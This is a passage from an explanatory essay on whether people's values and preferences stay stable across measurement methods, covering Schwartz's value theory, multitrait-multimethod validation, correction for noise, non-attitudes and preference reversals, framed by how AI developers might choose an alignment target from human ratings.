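# Which human values stay stable across different elicitation methods

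## What it means for a value to survive a change of method

Human values are the general goals and principles that people treat as important across situations, such as helping others, independence, security or respect for tradition. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires, economists infer something close to them from prices and purchases, and survey organisations compare them between countries. These methods often give different results. For example, someone who rates equality highly may give it little weight once a choice costs money. Anyone who wants to act on people's values then has to decide which result to believe, including AI developers, who train their systems on human ratings and choices. One proposal is to rely only on the values, or the comparisons between values, that come out the same whatever the method. How good this proposal is depends first on what counts as the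 same result.

### Values, preferences and ways of asking

Schwartz (2022), a psychologist whose questionnaires are among the most widely used in the field, lists six features that all values share. Values are beliefs tied to feeling, they refer to desirable goals, they apply across actions and situations, and they serve as standards for judging what people do. Each person also ranks them by importance, and their relative importance guides action. If a value holds across situations, it should also hold across questionnaires, since filling in a questionnaire is one more situation.

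A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y", so it ranks particular options, such as one patient over another for a transplant. A stated preference is what people say they would choose, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from their actual choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Under that definition, a survey answer that conflicts with a purchase is not evidence of a preference. Most economists did not go that far, so the conflict still needs explaining.

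An elicitation method is any procedure for finding out what someone values. Several common methods are value inventories, which are standard questionnaires that score a person on a fixed list of values. The rating and portrait items in the table below come from *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021). The ranking item comes from *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* (Merk, Schlotz and Falter, 2017), a German inventory of values at work. The best-worst task comes from *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024). The last three questions are invented.

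| Method | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Rating | How important is "equality" to you, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance)? |
| Portrait | "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." How much like you is this person? |
| Ranking | Put seven endings of "I love tasks where I…" in order, among them "work closely together with others". |
| Best-worst choice | Which of these five values is most important to you, and which is least? |
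| Price | What is the most you would pay each year to protect this wetland? |
| Choice between options | Two patients need the one available kidney. Which of them should get it? |
| Record of behaviour | (No question to the person.) How much did she give to charity last year? |

National surveys mostly put one of these formats to large samples. The European Social Survey, for instance, uses a set of 21 portraits.

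The response format limits the answers people can give. On a rating scale, respondents can call every value important, and Lake and colleagues note that people do tend to rate most values between "somewhat important" and "very important". In a ranking, they have to place some values below others. According to Schwartz, ranking gives the relative importance of each value and rating gives its absolute importance. Ranking also pushes one value down whenever another goes up, so the scores on k values must correlate with one another at −1/(k−1) on average. With seven values, that average is −0.17 regardless of who answers. Merk and colleagues used a statistical model to remove most of this effect, and the average correlation in their sample shrank to −0.09. Some of the disagreement between a rating and a ranking therefore comes from the scoring rather than the respondent.

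### Four things that can stay the same

"Stable" covers at least four different claims about values.

- *Structure* is the pattern of relations among values: which ones go together and which pull apart. Schwartz's theory arranges ten broad values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite.
- *Order* is one person's ranking of their own values.
- *Position* is where a person stands relative to other people on a single value.
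- *Magnitude* is the score itself.

Order and position are easy to confuse, partly because psychologists call the stability of position "rank-order stability" and the stability of a person's own order "ipsative stability". *Stick to your role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), a study of the values that language models express in different conversations, illustrates each with a question. The question about order is "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Benevolence?", and the question about position is "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Jane does?"

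The invented scores below, from 0 to 10, show how much the two can differ. Three people answer questions about helping others (H) and independence (I) under three methods.

| | Method A: H / I | Method B: H / I | Method C: H / I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 / 6 | 5 / 7 | 6 / 5 |
| Ben | 7 / 5 | 4 / 6 | 7 / 4 |
| Chloe | 6 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 8 / 3 |

Between methods A and B, people's positions stay the same. Ana is highest on both values and Chloe lowest, and the correlation across people is 1.0 for each value. But the order of the values changes for all three people, who put helping first under A and independence first under B. A researcher who looked only at the correlations would report perfect agreement, while someone trying to advise Ana would reach opposite conclusions about which value she puts first. Between A and C, all three keep helping above independence, but their positions on helping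 reverse, for a correlation of −1.0. The structure also changes, since people high on helping are high on independence under A and low on it under C.

Studies that follow people over time find milder versions of the same split. In *The Stability and Change of Value Structure and Priorities in Childhood*, 801 children answered a picture-based inventory three times at yearly intervals. The circular structure of their values did not change, but the average importance of conservation values (tradition, conformity, security) fell and that of openness to change rose. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* found medium-to-high stability in position among 465 high-school students over three years, although several averages shifted. Order requires a separate calculation, and *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* correlated each person's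 ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020, so that 1.0 meant an identical order. In these studies the date changed while the method stayed fixed, but a change of method can split the four senses in the same way.

Which sense matters depends on the use. An employer comparing applicants needs position. Someone who has to decide between helping and independence on Ana's behalf needs the order in which she ranks them. They also need something like magnitude to settle how much of one she would give up for the other. Most published evidence on agreement between methods concerns position.

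### The stable core and the shared core

The stable core is the set of values or comparisons on which one person's answers agree across a named set of methods. The shared core is the set of values that most people, or most societies, rank in a similar way. Neither implies the other. In the invented table, all three people agree with one another under method A and again under method B, but each person's answers change between the two methods, so they share a ranking under each method without having a stable core. A monk who puts tradition first on every test, in a town where everyone else puts it last, has a stable core that nobody else there shares.

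Schwartz's *An overview of the Schwartz theory of basic values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries. Individuals differ substantially in their value priorities, but the average priorities of most groups follow a similar order. These averages don't show whether any one person would give the same order by another method. Comparing them between countries also requires measurement invariance, which Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues define in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) as an instrument measuring the same construct in the same way in each group.

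### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists' standard test for agreement between methods comes from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). Campbell and Fiske define reliability as the agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, such as giving the same questionnaire twice. Validity is the agreement when the methods are as different as possible. The two lie on a continuum, because independence between methods is a matter of degree. They treat every test score as a mixture of the content the tester wants to measure and the influence of the procedure, which is called the method effect.

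Measuring one value by two methods isn't enough to separate the value's effect on the scores from the method's. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for several traits, each measured by several methods, with all the correlations in one table. The smallest possible case, shown here with invented numbers, has two values, helping and independence, each scored once by a rating scale and once from a record of choices.

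| | H, rated | I, rated | H, choices | I, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, rated | (0.70) | | | |
| I, rated | 0.50 | (0.75) | | |
| H, choices | **0.45** | 0.10 | (0.60) | |
| I, choices | 0.12 | **0.40** | 0.20 | (0.65) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. The bold numbers are the convergent correlations, between measurements of the same value by two methods. Campbell and Fiske's first requirement is that these be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing, and 0.45 and 0.40 meet it. They must also exceed the correlations between different values measured by different methods, which are much lower here (0.12 and 0.10). They should also exceed the correlations between different values measured by the same method. This holds for the choice record, where the two values correlate at 0.20, but not for the rating scale, where rated helping correlates more strongly with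 rated independence (0.50) than with helping as shown by people's choices (0.45). Since the two values barely correlate across methods, most of that 0.50 looks like a method effect, perhaps a habit of ticking high numbers. The last requirement, that the values relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, can only be tested with at least three values.

Campbell and Fiske thought failures like the one in the rating scale were probably typical, and the older data they collected support this view. In one data set from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

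Merk and colleagues give 0.30 to 0.50 as the typical range for convergent correlations, which they credit to Fiske and Campbell. *Convergent Validity and Discriminant Validity*, a teaching page from Statistics How To, gives stricter standards, with 0.70 usually recommended and 0.50 sometimes accepted. Correlations of 0.30 to 0.50 are modest, since two measures share 9% of their variance at 0.30 and 25% at 0.50. If scores follow a normal distribution, correlations in this range mean that 60% to 67% of people will fall on the same side of the median on both measures, compared with 50% by chance.

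Merk and colleagues gave 102 students both their own inventory and Schwartz's value survey, and the results fall around this range. Correlations between matching scales ran from 0.15, for tradition, to 0.57, for concern for society at large. The scale meant to match Schwartz's "power" correlated with it at 0.40, whereas the scale meant to match "achievement" correlated with "power" at 0.53. Their inventory rests on a different theory of values from Schwartz's, so the paired scales differ somewhat in content as well as format, and the correlations are probably lower than they would be if only the format had changed.

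### Correcting for noise

Random error drags correlations down, so 0.45 may hide a closer relation. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits the standard correction to the psychologist Charles Spearman, in 1904:

r_true = r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between two measures, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities, the share of the variance in each score that is not random error. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they widen the spread of both sets of scores without adding to the covariance. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads, so these errors make it too small. Dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities corrects for this. For helping in the invented matrix, with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.45 / √0.42, or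 about 0.69.

This can matter a good deal for values, because inventories are noisy. Schwartz reports average reliabilities of 0.61 for the value survey and 0.57 for the 21-portrait questionnaire. Two instruments with those reliabilities could measure the same thing and still correlate at only about 0.59. For the students above, the correction raises the correlation for independent thought from 0.41 to about 0.64. The correlation for tradition rises only from 0.15 to about 0.22, so noise doesn't explain why those two scales correlate so weakly. According to Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, this is the proper use of the formula, to help tell whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are really unrelated. The correction does not make Ana's two answers any less noisy, so anyone who has to act on them still faces the same measurement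 error.

### Agreement for a bad reason

The correction for noise assumes that errors are independent, but often they are not. People who want to look good may rate helping highly, say that a portrait of a generous person resembles them, and pick the charitable option while the experimenter watches. The three methods then agree partly because they all measure the wish to look good, and correcting the correlation for noise inflates it further.

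*Sample records for convergent validity correlations* includes an abstract comparing measures of national individualism. Two sets of scores that were not corrected for response styles, the habits people have in using a scale, correlated highly with each other, but neither was significantly related to how developed the nations were. Once the researchers controlled for response styles, the scores agreed with a different index that was already corrected, and both the scores and that index were related to development. Development is an indirect check on measures of individualism, but the two uncorrected sets seem to have agreed closely because of response styles rather than individualism.

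The matrix partly protects against a bias shared by both methods. If such a bias raised every correlation between the two methods in the invented example by 0.25, the convergent correlations would rise to 0.70 and 0.65, but those between different values would also rise, to 0.37 and 0.35. The gap would not change, which is why Campbell and Fiske advise judging a convergent correlation relative to its neighbours. This comparison does not detect a bias that affects only one value. If people exaggerate their helpfulness but have no reason to exaggerate their independence, only the convergent correlation for helping rises, and it can be mistaken for evidence of excellent validity. The remedy is to add a method that doesn't give people the same motive to exaggerate, such as an anonymous choice in which they must actually give something up.

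Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss as a method effect something that belongs to the person. Campbell and Fiske conceded that what one tester treats as a nuisance, another may treat as a trait. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, argue that differences between raters, occasions or domains often carry real information. For example, someone who values achievement most at work and least at home would be correct to rank it first on a questionnaire about work and last on one about home.

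### Four views and where they part

Researchers disagree mainly about how to interpret the part of an answer that changes with the method. Many psychologists hold that people have stable values and that instruments measure them imperfectly, so better measurement would resolve the disagreement between methods. A rival tradition in psychology and behavioural economics holds that people construct many of their answers on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent, and that there is often no prior answer to recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between incomplete preferences that a person could complete by discovery and those for which the outcome is "genuinely undetermined".

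The other two views concern what to do about it. One is that guidance should come only from values that survive every method, because any others may be artefacts of how people were asked. The other is that the alignment target (whatever an AI system is trained or designed to follow) should be wider than that or of a different kind, such as social norms or the conclusions people reach after reflection.

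Evidence can bear on the choice between them at five points:

1. Whether different inventories find the same values in the same person. If values are stable and the instruments merely noisy, most of the disagreement should disappear after correction.
2. Whether what people say they value matches what they choose, where the methods have much less in common and a wish to look good costs something.
3. Whether the common ranking of values across countries survives methods other than the questionnaires that produced it.
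4. How much guidance the stable part gives. A core that is silent on most hard choices is a poor thing to rely on alone, however trustworthy it is.
5. Which answer people keep after they see that their answers conflict. If they settle firmly on one of them, that one has some claim to be theirs. If the new answer depends on how someone points out the conflict, the case for construction gets stronger.

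## The view that people hold stable values which instruments measure imperfectly

When a person's results differ between two value inventories, a psychologist who believes in stable values concludes that the person has one set of values and that at least one inventory measured it badly. The most developed case for this view comes from Shalom Schwartz. For more than three decades he has argued that people everywhere recognise the same basic values but rank them differently, and that the values relate to one another in the same pattern across cultures.

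### From Rokeach's list to a theory

Schwartz built on the work of the psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose survey asked people to rank each of two lists of 18 values by importance. Rokeach gathered his values from earlier writing, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, and kept the ones that overlapped least. He wanted researchers to be able to compare values between any two countries, but in 1973 he admitted that he could not yet claim the list was comprehensive or universal. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, notes that Rokeach had no theory of what kinds of value there are, so he had no systematic way to choose them. As a result, the list left out power and tradition, as Schwartz points out in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey.

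Schwartz defines values as general goals that guide how a person or group lives. Security and independence qualify, but thirst and a liking for blue ties do not. Because values are goals, they differ mainly in what they aim at, so Schwartz looked for goals that every human group would need to talk about. He started from three requirements that all people face: meeting their biological needs, coordinating with others, and keeping their groups alive and working. Conformity, for example, helps with coordination and group survival because both depend on people restraining impulses that would hurt others.

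| Value | Central goal | Requirements behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Biological, coordination |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Biological, group |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | All three |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Coordination, group |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Group |
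| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | All three |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Coordination, group |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Coordination, group |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Biological |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Biological |

If values express needs people always have, people should hold them before a researcher asks. Schwartz's list of ten basic values also seems fairly complete. He reports in *Basic Human Values* that researchers in 18 countries added local values they thought were missing. The additions correlated with the existing values as expected, and no eleventh basic value emerged.

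### Why the values should form a circle

The three requirements explain which values exist. Schwartz explains how they relate by assuming that pursuing one value has consequences for the others. Someone who works every evening to win a promotion has less time for a friend who needs help, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence. Accepting inherited customs gets in the way of seeking novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity fit together because both lead to behaviour that a person's close group approves of. These conflicts come from practical features of human life that vary little between societies, so the pattern should also vary little.

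Compatible values sit side by side in a circle that follows the order of the table, with stimulation at the bottom next to self-direction at the top. Tradition and conformity share one wedge because both put social expectations ahead of the self. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) sits opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) sits opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. People can still pursue opposing values, but Schwartz notes that they do so in different acts and at different times.

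Schwartz gives a numerical criterion for when this prediction fails. Researchers map the survey items, placing items closer together the more strongly people's ratings of them correlate, and read off the order of the ten values around the map. They count the swaps of neighbouring values needed to turn that order into the predicted one. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 ways, ignoring rotations and mirror images, and a random arrangement would need fewer than five swaps less than 1% of the time. Schwartz first tested the theory in 20 countries, in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), and has since found the basic structure in samples from 67 nations.

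The circle also implies that if one value correlates strongly with something else, such as age, its neighbours should too, and the correlations should weaken steadily towards the opposite side. Among 5,867 Italians, Schwartz found that hedonism had the most negative correlation with age, at −0.35. The correlations for the other values, in order around the circle, were −0.29 for stimulation, −0.16 for self-direction, 0.13 for universalism, 0.14 for benevolence, 0.23 for conformity, 0.26 for tradition, 0.24 for security, −0.07 for power and −0.24 for achievement. They rise once and fall once, as the circle predicts. This is good evidence about how values are structured, but weaker evidence that each person has a fixed order of values, because questions with similar meanings would probably show similar correlations with age even if people made up their answers on the spot.

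### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz has always described the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, which researchers can divide wherever it is useful. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19 values. It splits self-direction into thought and action, security into personal and societal, and universalism into concern for all people, protection of nature and tolerance. It also splits benevolence, conformity and power into two values each, adds humility and "face" (protecting one's public image), and leaves the other four values whole. Data from 6,059 people in 10 countries supported the distinctions among the 19 values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) later examined a revised questionnaire for them with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

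The finer divisions can matter a lot. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued societal security were much more likely to think immigration had bad consequences, while valuing personal security made no difference. An inventory with questions mostly about crime and national defence could therefore give someone a different "security" score from one with questions mostly about health and a safe home, and both scores could be accurate. Some disagreements between methods may arise because the same name covers different parts of the continuum in different instruments.

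### How the two main questionnaires ask

The Schwartz Value Survey presents 56 or 57 values in two lists, each with a short explanation, such as "social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents first read a list and rate their most and least important values, which fixes the ends of the scale. They then rate the rest, from −1 to 7, as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz gives several reasons for using ratings instead of Rokeach's rankings. People may hold two values to be equally important, or may not see how to compare a personal goal like health with a social one like order. Some want to reject a value outright, which a ranking doesn't allow. In most everyday choices, he argues, people don't weigh every value precisely against every other.

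Rating abstract words is hard for people with little schooling. The Portrait Values Questionnaire avoids this by describing people through their goals, and it never mentions values. One portrait is of a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". They compare the portrait to themselves, rather than themselves to the portrait, so that they think about the goal in the portrait instead of their many other characteristics. Schwartz and his collaborators simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

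According to Schwartz, answering the survey requires people to have put their values into words and be able to report them, whereas the portraits only require them to recognise their own values in somebody else. The value survey had produced a poor circle in South Africa and Uganda. When Schwartz gave the portraits to Black South Africans and to 12-year-old Ugandan girls, the circle was much clearer, though a few values still overlapped. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for the stable-values view, because a simpler instrument should improve the results if the earlier failure came from the instrument.

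### The common ranking across countries

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that average rankings of values are mostly similar across nations, which a shared structure alone would not guarantee. Their main data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, ranging from 170 adults in Jerusalem to 3,120 people in Finland. To check the result, they added about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54. The three sets of nations overlap and together cover 63.

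Everyone answered the Schwartz Value Survey in their own language. Schwartz and Bardi averaged the ratings of the items belonging to each value, then shifted each sample's scores to centre on 4.00. The shift removes national habits in using the scale, such as a tendency to call everything important, without changing the order in which a sample ranks its values. The table shows the average ratings, with ranks in brackets.

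| Value | General samples, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 (1) | 4.68 (1) | 4.59 (1) |
| Self-direction | 4.42 (2.5) | 4.45 (2) | 4.58 (2) |
| Universalism | 4.42 (2.5) | 4.41 (3) | 4.25 (3) |
| Security | 4.38 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 3.99 (5) |
| Conformity | 4.19 (5) | 4.17 (5) | 3.98 (6) |
| Achievement | 3.85 (6) | 3.85 (6) | 4.02 (4) |
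| Hedonism | 3.73 (7) | 3.41 (7) | 3.82 (7) |
| Stimulation | 3.08 (8) | 2.92 (9) | 3.43 (8) |
| Tradition | 2.85 (9) | 3.02 (8) | 2.73 (9) |
| Power | 2.35 (10) | 2.38 (10) | 2.39 (10) |

The teachers' ranking of values correlates at 0.98 with the ranking in the general samples, and the students' ranking correlates at 0.96. Giving equal weight to eight regions of the world, instead of to each nation, did not change the ranking for teachers or students.

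An average can hide disagreement, so Schwartz and Bardi also compared each national sample with the average of all the other samples of its type. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the general samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, and 83% of all samples had a correlation of at least 0.80. The main exceptions were in Africa. In every black African sample, conformity ranked first on average and self-direction was unusually low, and students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. The lowest correlation, for Ugandan students, was 0.57.

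These correlations overstate the agreement between groups, who agree much more on which values come last than on the order at the top. Three values (stimulation, tradition and power) score far below the other seven. A country that rated the top seven exactly equal, and the bottom three equal at some lower level, would therefore still correlate at 0.91 with the averages for the 13 nations. American students and teachers in Singapore both correlate at 0.89 with the common ranking, although the students put achievement second and universalism seventh, and the teachers put security first and self-direction fifth.

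Schwartz and Bardi also tested whether the order depended on which items they included. They randomly split the items for each value into two halves twenty times and compared the resulting rankings. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, so a different selection of items would probably have given a similar but not identical order.

People might also rate benevolence high and power low to look good. Schwartz and Bardi reply that, in data from Finland and Israel, people more inclined to present themselves favourably did not consistently rate the popular values higher. This reasonably answers the worry that some respondents exaggerate more than others. But if everyone exaggerated their benevolence by the same amount, benevolence would rise in the ranking even though its ratings were uncorrelated with this inclination.

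### Why benevolence comes first and power last

Schwartz and Bardi explain the order by what societies need from their members. The most important need is cooperation within families and other close groups, since a group full of conflict may not survive. Next, people must be willing to work, solve problems and come up with new ideas. Finally, they must be able to satisfy some of their own desires, or they will stop contributing.

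Benevolence comes first because it motivates people to cooperate even when nobody is watching. Universalism extends the same concern to strangers, which matters in schools and workplaces but less within the family, and it can weaken people's loyalty to their own group during a conflict with another. Self-direction ranks high because it encourages inventive work and satisfies the individual, usually without harming others. Security and conformity reduce conflict, but they also discourage innovation and stop people from doing some of what they want. Achievement falls in the middle because ambitious people work hard for the group but also compete with its other members. Hedonism and stimulation serve mainly the individual, so parents and teachers have little reason to promote them. Tradition concerns abstract beliefs and symbols more than the everyday behaviour others depend on. Power comes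 last because pursuing it often means dominating or exploiting others.

The same reasoning applies to the African exceptions. Households in those nations averaged more than ten people, often of several generations, and Schwartz and Bardi argue that so many people can live together only if they follow rules closely. Independence disrupts such a household, and children have little privacy in which to develop it.

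Schwartz and Bardi call this account tentative, and they developed it after seeing the ranking. It could probably have explained a somewhat different order too. If conformity had come second, for example, they could have cited its contribution to group harmony. The household argument is easier to test, because it implies that conformity should become less important as households shrink.

### Disagreement as error around a real quantity

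The step from these findings to stable individual values relies on the idea of a latent variable, a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and infer from its effects on several measurements. A simple version of the model is:

X_ivm = λ_vm · V_iv + B_im + e_ivm

Here X_ivm is the score of person i on value v by method m. V_iv is how important the value really is to that person, and λ_vm is how strongly the method picks it up. B_im is the person's habit with that method, such as ticking high numbers, and e_ivm is random error. The important assumption is that V is the same for every method, so it has no subscript m. Ana has one level of benevolence, and any difference between her rating and her portrait answers comes from the other three terms.

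Each of these terms needs a different correction. The habit B raises or lowers all of a person's answers together, so subtracting that person's average rating largely removes it. Schwartz recommends such a correction, which leaves only the relative importance of each value. Random error shrinks as researchers average over more items. Estimating the links λ from the correlations among items requires a statistical model, usually confirmatory factor analysis. That method needs at least three items per value, so Schwartz and colleagues wrote 57 items for their 19 values.

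If the model is right, scores from two instruments should correlate more strongly for the same value than for different values, and more strongly still once noise is corrected for. Schwartz gave Israeli students both of his questionnaires. Scores for the same value had correlations from 0.44 (conformity) to 0.70 (stimulation), and each of these was higher than any correlation between that value and a different one on the other questionnaire. Spearman's correction, using reliabilities of 0.48 and 0.63, raises the correlation for conformity from 0.44 to 0.80, which under this model means that much of the apparent disagreement about conformity is noise.

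For tradition, however, the same correction turns 0.50 into 1.13, which is impossible for a correlation. Sampling error may be partly responsible, but the reliabilities are also a problem. They measure how well the items for one value agree with one another, and Schwartz deliberately chose items that cover different sides of each value. The items for power, for instance, ask about both wealth and authority. The formula counts this variety as random error and corrects too much. When students answered the portraits again two weeks later, their scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.88 with their first ones, so they were steadier than the item reliabilities suggest. Corrected correlations between value inventories are therefore better treated as upper estimates.

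### What would count against the view

Stable values can still change over a person's life. Schwartz expects people to adapt their values to their circumstances, usually by giving more importance to whatever they can attain. For example, people whose jobs allow them freedom come to value self-direction more. Security and material wealth are exceptions, because they matter more to people who lack them. On this view, a person's values should change in response to changes in their life, but not because a researcher has reworded a question.

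Some wording effects are large, though. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart measured "materialist" values by asking people to choose among goals for their country, one of which was "fighting rising prices". Schwartz cites an experiment that replaced that goal with "creating more jobs", which substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. The jobs version produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices version produced more when inflation was high. Schwartz concludes that the questions were too tied to current events to measure basic values.

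That is a fair diagnosis of those questions, but the same reply could protect the view from any evidence. Whenever answers shifted with the wording, a defender could say that the question had measured an opinion instead of a value. To avoid this, the defender has to decide what makes a good value question before seeing the results. By Schwartz's criteria, a good item names a goal that applies across situations, asks how important it is, and falls in its expected region of his circle of values.

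The view would be hard to defend if the same people ranked their values differently on two inventories that met those criteria, by more than random error and habits of scale use could explain. It would also be hard to defend if longer and clearer inventories agreed no better than short ones, or if the circle did not appear among people who plainly understood the questions. Schwartz compared his two questionnaires by correlating people's scores on each value, and by comparing the average order of values in whole samples, which correlated at 0.95 among the Israeli students. Neither comparison shows whether an individual student ranked the same value first on both.

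## The view that answers are constructed by the question

Researchers in the rival tradition, which spans political science, psychology and economics, doubt that a value always has a true level for instruments to measure. If people often have no settled answer until someone asks, two methods could give different results for the same person without either being wrong, and no better instrument would resolve the difference.

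### Answers from people with no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions roughly every two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if everyone had flipped a coin. Converse estimated that the figure for members of Congress would be about 18 in 20.

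People's answers from four years earlier predicted their latest answers as well as their answers from two years earlier did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the older answers would have predicted less well. Converse could find only two explanations. Either people deliberately switched sides at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsense, or some people had perfectly stable opinions and the rest answered at random.

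If a share *s* of people have stable opinions and the others flip a coin, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Agreement of 65% then means that only 30% of people have a stable opinion. Agreement doesn't depend on the time between answers, which is why the older answers predict just as well. Consistent answers are also weaker evidence of an opinion than they seem, because a quarter of the coin-flippers will take the same side three times in a row and would make up more than a third of the people who look consistent.

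Converse tested this model on the question he thought most likely to fit it, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. The model fitted almost perfectly. It fitted other questions a little less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds. He concluded that large parts of the public have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. Researchers call an answer from someone who holds no view a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the term to some of the human ratings that train AI systems.

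To check whether the questions were badly written, as a believer in stable values might argue, Converse picked out people who had raised a topic themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much steadier, nearly as stable as party loyalty, the steadiest attitude he measured. The wording therefore worked well enough for people who already cared about the issue. This is a problem for Spearman's correction, which uses a single reliability figure for everyone. That figure can average over people with firm opinions and people with none, and applying the correction then means assuming that both groups have a true score.

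Different issues engaged different people, and no issue engaged a clear majority. In *Belief systems today*, Kinder (2006) argues that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes people hold with conviction as to non-attitudes. Converse also asked about policies, which are narrower than values, and someone can care a great deal about fairness but have no idea who should run the power stations.

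### The two bets

Non-attitudes vary at random. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked for answers that would vary predictably with the method. They used pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | +$3.95 |
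| $ bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | +$3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students saw 12 such pairs and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic report the results for six of the pairs, which had no bets in common. The other six gave almost identical results. The students chose the P bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the $ bet they had turned down. When they had chosen the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 6% of the time. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other.

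Economists usually assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking. Choosing and pricing should be equivalent here, because a person's lowest selling price is the amount of cash they consider exactly as good as the bet. Suppose someone chooses the P bet but prices it at $4 and the $ bet at $6. Writing ~ for "as good as" and ≺ for "worse than", their answers imply:

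$6 ~ $ bet ≺ P bet ~ $4

These answers imply that the person would rather have $4 than $6. Either their preferences are circular, or at least one price differs from what the bet is worth to them when they choose.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simpler explanation, carelessness. They assumed that each student truly preferred one of the two bets but made slips, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let *p* be the probability that a student truly prefers the P bet. Under this model, the answers in the first experiment require *p*(1 − *p*) to be about 0.295. Since *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, slips of this kind cannot explain the data. However, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that more flexible models of noise can explain many such experiments.

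In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had one student choose between two bets three times and price each bet three times. He always chose the safer bet and always priced it at 400 points, yet he priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. His answers are hard to explain as noise, because each method gave a consistent order and the two orders were opposite. The experiment used real payoffs and lengthy instructions, and 11 of its 14 participants reversed their preferences at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same effect among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

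### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott recognised that preference reversals threatened the theory of choice. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), they began with thirteen possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott paid special incentives, controlled for income and task order, and let people say they were indifferent. They also checked whether people were inflating their prices as a bargaining tactic, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained.

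Reversals persisted when other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of the participant. Slovic credits two later teams with eliminating them in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though Collins and James (2015) describe one of those results as only a reduction. Even if the reversals disappeared, that does not show whether preferences are stable or constructed by the question. Someone who believes in stable preferences can say that the market helped people discover what they wanted, but the penalties also gave people a reason to make their answers match whether or not they had a prior preference.

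### How the response format changes the weights

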